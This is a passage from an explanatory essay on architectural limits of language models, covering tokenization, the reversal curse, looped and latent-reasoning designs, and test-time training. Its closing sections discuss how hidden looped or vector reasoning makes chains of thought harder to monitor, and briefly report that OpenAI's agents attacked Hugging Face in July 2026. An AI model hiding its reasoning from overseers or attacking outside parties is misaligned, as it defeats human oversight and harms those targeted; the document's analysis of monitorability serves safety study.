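Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, inserted commas so that the digits were grouped from the right, as in the last row of the table. This greatly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It is good evidence of a blind spot, because only the split changed, while the sums and the models' weights stayed the same. Without commas, the errors followed regular patterns, which suggests that the models were using a systematic method rather than guessing roughly. Some developers avoid the problem by giving every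 digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models as doing this, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models still have tokens for numbers of up to three digits.

The evidence about letters is harder to interpret. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about words and other strings of 4 to 10 characters:

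| Task | GPT-4o | Average of the seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count how often a letter occurs | 89% | 77% |
| Count the different letters | 66% | 48% |
| Find a letter's first position | 65% | 44% |
| Find a letter's last position | 63% | 32% |

The models were worse at finding a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token, as we would expect if tokens hide letters. But in the counting tasks, the number of tokens in a word made little difference, and the length of the word and the correct count mattered more. Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenization affects some character tasks much more than others.

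Their comparison can't show how well these models would count if they saw letters, because the models receive tokens instead, whether a word has one token or four. But it does suggest that the models also have trouble with counting itself. The fixed number of layers doesn't explain this trouble, since a network can in principle count in a few layers. Some small models hardly seem to count at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly everything.

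*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length by giving eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Random strings contain few familiar pieces, so tokenizers cut them into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. If tokens hide letters, the random strings should be easier for models to count, though not for a person. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, but 23 of those favoured the random strings, so the effect is real but far from universal.

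### Practice, written letters and bytes

The simplest remedy is to write the word out as "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y". Each letter then usually gets its own token, and the model can keep a running count. A one-line program can also count the letters without error. Reasoning models can write out letters without being told to, but reasoning doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% of the time with it.

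Models may also need training to use the tool well. In *StringLLM* (2024), three small models that wrote programs to answer questions about random strings got 14% to 22% right. After further training on such tasks, they got 67% to 74% right, and their scores on general tests hardly changed.

A model can be designed to read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. In English, each letter is one byte. Reading bytes takes more computation because a text has at least four times as many bytes as tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation by grouping bytes into patches, which are long where the next byte is easy to predict and short where it is hard. The main network runs once per patch, while smaller networks handle the individual bytes. This design matched token-based models at sizes of up to 8 billion parameters.

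*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang and Wang, 2025) introduced H-Net, a model that learns where to divide text. With the same computation and data, H-Net did better than a strong token-based model and coped better with changes to individual characters. This comes close to testing whether a blind spot comes from a model's design, because the two models differed in design but used the same data.

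In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted a finished model, Olmo 3 7B, to read bytes instead of tokens, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model did far better than the original on questions about characters and roughly as well on most other tasks. But its extra training apparently included exercises like those in CUTE, so practice may explain some of the gain.

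Minixhofer and colleagues also report that, as of December 2025, every leading language model still used tokens made of words or parts of words. The new designs therefore can't explain why the leading models got better at spelling. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both read tokens, but in Uzan and Pinter's test GPT-3.5 found a letter's first position 29% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. Size and training data are more likely causes. In the Qwen3.5 family, for example, accuracy at counting the characters in a string rose with size, from 70% with 2 billion parameters to 96% with 27 billion. Developers also now have models that write out their reasoning or run code.

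Every model did very badly on one of Larni and colleagues' tasks, which was to copy out the characters between two given positions, such as the 1,204th and the 1,251st, from a text of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. This failure makes a model less useful for editing but no less like a person, since people couldn't do the task without tedious counting either.

A poor sense of letters makes a model a worse simulation of human thinking. People use the letters and sounds of words without effort when they enjoy a pun, notice a misspelling or guess what an invented word means. The experiment with Italian pseudowords suggested that a model's guesses about invented words can depend on where the tokenizer splits them. A program that counts letters makes the model more useful but doesn't give it people's effortless sense of how words are spelled and sound.

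### Facts that work in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this with facts from their training. They invented facts about people who don't exist, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", wrote 30 versions of each, and trained GPT-3 on them. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. Then the researchers asked new questions in both directions:

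| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, where the question gave a description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, adding more data and including other facts stated in both orders didn't help.

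The training objective explains why. For a sentence "A is B", a model reduces

−log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

The last term trains the model to predict B from A. Since no term trains it to predict A from B, training does not directly push the model to store the connection in a form it can use when given B.

The problem nearly disappears when the fact is in the context window. GPT-3 models of every size then answered at least 96.7% of the reversed questions correctly, and most answered all of them. When the sentence about Hawthorne and the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" are both in the window, attention can match the title in the question with the title in the sentence and retrieve the name next to it. The order within the sentence hardly matters, because the name and the title both come before the model's answer. The models could therefore use the relation in reverse,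 but couldn't retrieve the fact from their weights when given the title instead of the name.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order the real facts appeared in during training, and GPT-4 may have been trained not to disclose facts about private people.

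### Turning a fact round

A scaffold can work around the problem by looking up the fact and adding it to the context window. Changing the training data can also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact. This largely solved the problem on reversal tests.

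One surprising remedy adds no new facts to the training data. If the data states who Alice's husband is, the method in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds a sentence saying that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, which is true by definition. Before training on such sentences, an ordinary model never named the wife when given the husband. Afterward, it did so nearly half the time. So a model that reads and writes from left to right can learn to reverse facts if its training encourages it.

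The alternative design is a text-diffusion model, which is trained to fill in randomly hidden words using the words on both sides. To write, it starts with an entirely hidden text and fills it in over several rounds. Given "___ is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it has to predict the name from the title, which an ordinary model never has to do with this sentence.

But the blank comes before the title there, while it comes after it in "*Abyssal Melodies* is by ___". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how practice with the first can help with the second. In a network with one layer, the support that a visible word B gives to the answer A is

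(attention to B) × (strength of the link from B to A)

Only the attention depends on B's position. Training in one order strengthens the link, and a question in the other order can use the same link if the blank still attends to B. In a simple experiment, such a network trained in only one order answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly, while a left-to-right network answered none correctly.

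How a model encodes positions also made a large difference. With short sequences, the same diffusion network scored 11.5% when it added position information to the words, 43.1% with the usual modern method, and 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention by distance. This result meets the test for a blind spot almost perfectly, although the network was tiny and the task was to match letters.

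Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training models to fill in blanks helped with reversal only if the name was sometimes among the hidden words. If it never was, accuracy fell to 0%. They also trained an ordinary left-to-right model on passages with a blanked-out copy in front, and it learned to reverse some facts without any change to its architecture. The networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse differed as much as those of two separate facts. The models had apparently learned each direction separately instead of storing one fact they could use in both directions.

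Results for full-size diffusion models are mixed. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) asked models for the next or the previous line of a poem. The 8-billion-parameter diffusion model LLaDA scored 48.8% forwards and 42.4% backwards, while GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA was somewhat better backwards, but the gap between its two scores is smaller mainly because it did much worse forwards. *DiffER* (2026) found that diffusion models still fail on some reversed questions. It attributes about 27% of the errors to names of several tokens, which a model may fill in piece by piece.

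Leading models have improved without adopting this design. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, they first checked whether each model could complete a fact in its original paragraph. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do this for 95% to 98% of the facts, so lack of data explains few of their errors. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine points to two.

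GPT-5's remaining gap therefore closed mostly because of written reasoning. We are less sure why the gap was only nine points to begin with, but the most likely reason is that large training sets contain many facts in both orders. GPT-4's 33% isn't comparable because it comes from different questions.

In multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than others. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models know the connection in both directions and merely fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that a model given four bands to choose from can start from each name and check, in the direction it learned, whether that band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reasoning may help similarly by letting the model write down candidates and test them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models answering simple questions often write down related facts first, which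 could help them recall the right candidate.

People also find it harder to recall things in reverse. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and everyone sometimes recognises a name they couldn't have recalled. A gap of nine points might therefore resemble human recall, but a drop from 96.7% to 0.1% would not. The reversal curse makes a model worse at simulating a person mainly when it has to rely on facts that appeared in only one order in its training data. If the simulated person's life story is in the context window, the model can use those facts in both directions.

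### Writing without an eraser

An ordinary language model can't go back and change a token. Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime and wants the answer before the explanation. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, then 30% of its replies begin with the wrong answer. The explanation now has to follow a "yes", and in most texts a writer who says yes goes on to defend it. If the model corrects itself with probability *r*, the share of replies that end up wrong is

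0.3 × (1 − r)

If a model's first answer is wrong 30% of the time, its final answer is wrong 27% of the time if it corrects one mistake in ten, and 6% if it corrects four in five. The model may be able to recall that 7 × 13 is 91, but it needs to write this before it answers or retract a wrong answer afterwards.

A user can ask a model to reason before it answers, and a scaffold can discard a bad draft and start again. A search program can help a model recover from a hopeless first step, as it did in the Game of 24. Training helps too, as it did when R1-Zero learned to stop and try again. Reasoning models usually make their false starts in a separate text before the reply, so the reply leaves them out. But the mistakes stay in the model's context while it works and may still mislead it.

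Diffusion models come closer to being able to erase what they have written. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes how LLaDA fills in all the hidden words at once, then hides the ones it is least sure of and tries them again. This should help with uncertain guesses, but mistakes the model is confident about would remain. It also takes a lot of computation, because LLaDA can't reuse stored keys and values and has to process the whole text again in every round.

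*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that does better on average than earlier models of its kind. But the paper acknowledges that models which write in one direction still dominate, so the leading models' greater ability to recover from a bad start comes mainly from training them to reason and correct themselves in writing.

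A model that can't delete what it has written can still simulate someone talking well, because speakers can't take back their words either. Someone who blurts out 24 in answer to the lily problem has to add "no, wait, 47". But writers can delete the 24 before anyone reads it, and a model that answers without reasoning first can't. This makes it less useful for essays and programs, and a worse simulation of the people who revise them.

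## Adding internal loops and lasting memory to the model

People can think for longer before they speak, and they remember some of what they read the week before. A standard language model can't do either by itself, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and reading doesn't change the weights. Written reasoning works around the fixed number of layers, and stored notes work around the unchanged weights. Some developers are now trying to remove both limits by changing the models themselves.

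### Running the same layers again

A looped model sends each token through some of its layers more than once before it predicts the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into lists of numbers, *e*. The middle four form a core that repeatedly revises a second set of lists, *s*, and the last two turn the final version into a prediction:

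s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

P(next token) = last layers(sᵣ)

With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

The core receives *e* again in every loop, much as a person rereads a question while working on it. Without this repeated input, the process would be unstable. The random start makes the core more likely to reach the same result from any starting point.

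During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops randomly around an average of 32 so the model would learn to work with few loops or many. They traced errors back through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use constant. The training text didn't need to contain worked reasoning. More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes by a lot, and school mathematics questions benefited from more loops than simple science questions did.

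In theory, loops remove the fixed limit on depth. If a model tracks the five cups by combining swaps in pairs, it needs four more layers each time the number of swaps doubles. Each doubling repeats the same operation, so a suitable four-layer core could handle it by looping once more.

Looping a model's layers mainly reduces the memory needed for weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs about as much computation per token as a model with 44 separate layers, and has to store as many keys and values. When its developers had both runs share keys and values, the model got worse.

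Looping also takes more computation than written reasoning when the model has a lot to read. Suppose an 80-layer model reads a question of 10,000 tokens and writes nine tokens of reasoning before its answer. It makes 10,009 forward passes, one per token, and its longest chain of computation is 800 layers. If it instead runs all its layers ten times on every token of the question and writes no reasoning, the chain is also 800 layers long, but this takes as much computation as 100,000 passes.

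A model that looped only on the tokens that need it would avoid most of this extra computation. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a small router to set how many times each token goes through the repeated layers. Raschka describes a comparison between this design and an ordinary transformer with equal training compute. The ordinary transformer did better at the smallest model size. Mixture-of-Recursions often did better at larger sizes, but the two were very close when given the most training compute.

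Loops and written reasoning can also work together. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a programming model did best with just one extra loop. Combining this loop with written reasoning improved its scores by more than the sum of the two separate gains. One explanation is that writing divides a problem into steps and looping improves the work on each step.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Another method keeps the chain of thought but leaves out the words. After each forward pass, an ordinary model picks a token, and the numbers for that token enter the bottom layer. Coconut, introduced by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the token and feeds the numbers from the top layer directly into the bottom layer. Each of these lists of numbers, which they call a continuous thought, isn't limited to the roughly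 17 bits a written token can carry.

They trained the model in stages, starting with questions that had fully written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. They scored only the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts could contain anything that helped the model predict what came next.

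The model was GPT-2, already old and small. It solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and puzzles about invented categories (ProsQA), which required finding a chain of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus".

| Method | School mathematics | Invented categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with blank tokens instead of continuous thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
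| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On mathematics, written reasoning was more accurate than Coconut but used 25 tokens on average, against about eight for Coconut, including its continuous thoughts. Each continuous thought takes a forward pass, as a token does, so these counts are a rough guide to computation. Hao and colleagues also trained models to skip some of the written steps. Those models lost accuracy quickly, so with a similar number of passes Coconut was more accurate than shortened written reasoning.

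Hao and colleagues say the puzzle result arises because a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 33%, to a category called "lempus" after one continuous thought. After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which lay on a different branch. A model that had written "lempus" would have had to continue from there or start again.

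This explanation is less convincing because the model with blank tokens scored 96.6%, even though those tokens carried no result from one pass to the next. Most of the gain on these puzzles therefore came from the staged training. On mathematics, the continuous thoughts themselves seem to have helped, since Coconut scored ten points higher than the version with blank tokens.

Other researchers have varied what the model feeds back and how it learns to do so. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes SoftThinking, in which the model feeds back a blend of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For the lily problem, the blend might be 30% "24" and 70% "47". According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model to give the right answer and to match, at certain steps, the internal state of a model that writes out its reasoning.

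All this guidance may be necessary, since Coconut did no better than answering directly when it was trained without the stages. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) raises a similar worry about loops. They could in principle replace much of a chain of thought, but ordinary training checks only the predicted token, so a model may never learn useful hidden steps. Geiping and colleagues see learning from ordinary text as an advantage of their model, and it improves with more loops, which shows that it did learn something. It is less clear whether it could learn the equivalent of a long written solution this way.

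Training on hidden steps is also slow, because each step depends on the one before. Six continuous thoughts need seven passes in a row, whereas a model can process all the tokens of a written solution in parallel during training.

### Small networks that revise their answers

In June 2025, a tiny looped network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) seemed to show how much loops could achieve. It has a slow module and a fast one, a design based on the brain. Its creators reported that it solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, with only 27 million parameters and 1,000 training tasks.

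ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested this on private puzzles. According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a reader's summary, HRM scored 32% on them and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the slow and fast modules. An outer loop, which repeatedly refines the network's result, contributed much more, especially during training. Most of the score came from memorising solutions to the particular tasks in the evaluation, and practice on other tasks helped little.

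The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced the two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters, which keeps a current answer and a separate internal state and revises both. ARC Prize reports that TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. But in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a substantial part of the ARC-AGI-1 score came from running the network on many altered versions of each puzzle and using a program outside the network to take a majority vote.

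Both networks show that repeated revision can make a very small network much more capable at one kind of puzzle. They are weak evidence that deliberation needs both a slow and a fast module, or that repeated revision would help a general language model as much.

### Looped models in commercial use

By November 2026, at least two companies had said they were offering looped language models, and Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quotes both. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 repeats a group of layers, 28 of them according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for every token. Raschka also describes Ouro, an earlier research model from ByteDance.

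| Model | Parameters | Layers it repeats | Times it runs them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 on average in training |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | its middle layers | 3 |
| GLM-5.4 | about 750 billion | 28 | 2 |

The two largest models loop only two or three times. Nanbeige's developers found that further loops brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Ouro has a mechanism for stopping early, but its published software runs all four loops. A model that always loops twice has more depth on every token, but it can't run extra loops for harder tokens.

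Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the announcement contained no benchmark scores, so the claim has little support so far.

The evidence on Inkling 2 Mini is better. Its developers say that looping lets it reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor* reports tests by Artificial Analysis in which it performed level with Qwen3.8-27B but wrote 38% more tokens. It still used about 2.8 times less computation, probably largely because it uses only a fifth as many parameters per token. Z.ai likewise admits that GLM-5.4 tends to go through long reasoning repeatedly. Looping may still make each model write less than an unlooped version would, but these comparisons don't show it.

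The evidence about the leading American models is mostly rumour. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but stresses that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The OpenAI chief scientist's statement about Astra's depth would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) describes an outside project's guess about how Anthropic built that model. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* repeats a third-hand report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique.

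### Why the weights stay fixed

More loops would give a model more time on a question, but wouldn't help it remember the answer next week. It needs stored text or changed weights to do that, and companies have several reasons not to change the weights.

One copy of a model can serve many people at once. If everything a user wrote changed the weights, each user would need a separate copy, which for Llama 3.1 70B takes about 140 gigabytes. A small adapter for each user, like the one that turned Llama into Centaur, would need much less space. But learning also takes more computation and memory than reading. A training step uses roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass and has to store many intermediate results.

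New learning can also damage old knowledge. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves its memory of one contract may make it worse at chemistry. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Companies also test a model before release on the assumption that it will stay the same afterward. But if the model learned from every web page it read, anyone who could get it to read a page could train it a little.

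### Taking training steps while reading

Test-time training changes some of the weights anyway. Any text can serve as training material, because it shows the model which token actually comes next. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the method with a transformer that has no attention and sees only the latest token. After reading token *xₜ*, it updates its weights *W* by

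Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), where ℓₜ(W) = −log P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, W)

The gradient ∇ℓₜ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the model moves its weights the opposite way, and the learning rate η determines how far. Without these updates, the network would forget each token as soon as it read the next, but with them its weights retain a trace of everything it has read.

To illustrate this kind of memory, suppose the network holds a table with one score for each blood pressure that might follow the words "blood pressure". When the network reads a value it had given probability *p*, that value's score rises by η × (1 − p), and the other scores fall in proportion to their own probabilities. Surprising values therefore change the table more than expected ones. If 120, 128 and 125 start out equally likely and η is 2, then after reading them in that order, the network gives 125 a probability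 of about 66%, 128 about 19% and 120 about 14%.

This memory favours the latest value, which is usually the one a nurse needs. Many models fail to report that value when old ones accumulate in their context. But this memory would be poor at answering questions about an earlier value, such as the blood pressure on arrival.

Full-sized models need versions of test-time training that use less computation. According to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), updating every chosen layer on the full prediction error would take a lot of computation and prevent the model from processing pieces of the text in parallel. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), the model reads the whole text once and stores the keys and values. It is then trained on short, randomly chosen passages from the text, which changes only the weights that produce queries. The stored keys and values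 stay the same, but better queries may help the model find the right passage.

Titans, a design by researchers at Google, adds a small network to the model to serve as a separate memory. This memory changes as the model reads, especially when the text is surprising. Old contents fade at a rate the model learns to control. Nested Learning, a later proposal from Google, divides a model into parts that learn at different speeds. Some parts change often and hold recent material, while others change rarely, which should protect older knowledge.

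### What a memory in weights loses

A memory with a fixed number of weights doesn't grow with the text, so using it takes the same amount of computation after a million tokens as after a thousand. But it can't keep everything. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stored keys and values for about 430,000 tokens already contain more numbers than all the model's weights, so a memory that is only part of the model has to compress a text of that length heavily. It can probably keep the plot of a novel and the habits of its characters, but would easily lose a telephone number that appears once.

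Fading makes this worse for old material. If a memory keeps 99.9% of its contents at each token, 37% is left after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A design that can slow the fading of important material does better, but like compaction, it has to predict which material will be important.

Moving a fact from the context window into the weights may also bring back the reversal curse, which nearly disappears when the fact is in context. Test-time training on next-token prediction uses the kind of objective that causes the curse, so an agent that learned its notes this way might be able to name a client's lawyer but be unable to name the client when given the lawyer's name.

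The weights would store mistakes as well. An agent that trains on its own wrong calculation becomes more likely to repeat it, and deleting the calculation from its history no longer helps. Some of these faults are useful for simulating people, who also forget exact wording and hold on to early mistakes. A model that remembers the gist of a conversation but loses the details would be more like a person in this respect than one that can repeat 50 digits perfectly.

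### Functions that would move into the model

If these designs worked well, a model could do several things that now require scaffolds or long context windows. It could control how long it thinks by learning when to stop looping, and with a lasting memory it would rely less on searchable notes and summaries. Dearnaley's third claim, that the need for scaffolding depends on how models behave at very long context lengths, would then matter less, because a month of work wouldn't have to fit into the window.

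Current loops add far less depth than writing does. An 80-layer model that runs all its layers twice goes through 160 layers in sequence before producing its next token. If the same model runs its layers once per token but writes 500 tokens first, the sequence is 40,080 layers long.

If adding internal loops and lasting memory worked, the conjecture would describe the transformers of 2023 but not their successors. That would also support Ruthenis on one point, since long deliberation would work better with a different architecture, even though written reasoning came first. Some scaffolding would remain either way, such as the tools that run and test a model's programs.

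### Less reasoning to read

Written reasoning lets people check what a model is doing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls this a lucky side effect, because developers introduced written reasoning to make models more capable. If the intermediate results are lists of numbers ("neuralese"), people can't read them directly. The report about Astra therefore caused alarm. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

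The alarm about looping was partly misdirected. Raschka points out that looping doesn't remove the written chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and the model may then write less. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* likewise finds no reason why 32 layers run twice should be harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. The concern should be how much the model can work out between one written token and the next. Coconut is more worrying in this respect, because its chain of computation can be as long as that of written reasoning but produces no text.

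OpenAI's statement that Astra is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4 is reassuring only if depth has to grow a lot before hidden reasoning becomes dangerous, which is uncertain. The same post mentions an experiment in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If loops had the same effect, doubling a model's depth would let it do tasks about six times as long without written reasoning. The post's author isn't confident in the figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

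Greenblatt's more specific worry is that someone could train a model with few loops and later run it with many. Geiping and colleagues' model, which averaged 32 loops in training, could make good use of 64. However, not every looped model can do this, and larger models use small numbers of loops, which suggests that adding more may not be worthwhile.

Readable reasoning proved valuable after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to find out what had happened (Kahn, 2026). Mint's *Caution* says OpenAI acknowledged that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model. This doesn't show that loops caused the decrease, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

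Developers could keep some of a looped model's reasoning readable by training it to produce text at regular points. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* suggests this approach in proposing to supervise only selected steps. The gaps between those points would have to be short, and the text would have to reflect the hidden computation, which even ordinary written reasoning doesn't always do.

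Lasting memory in weights raises the same problem over longer periods. A person can find and delete a false or private fact in an agent's notes, but a fact spread across thousands of weights is much harder to find or remove. The operator can restore an earlier copy of the model, but that also erases everything else the agent has learned since.
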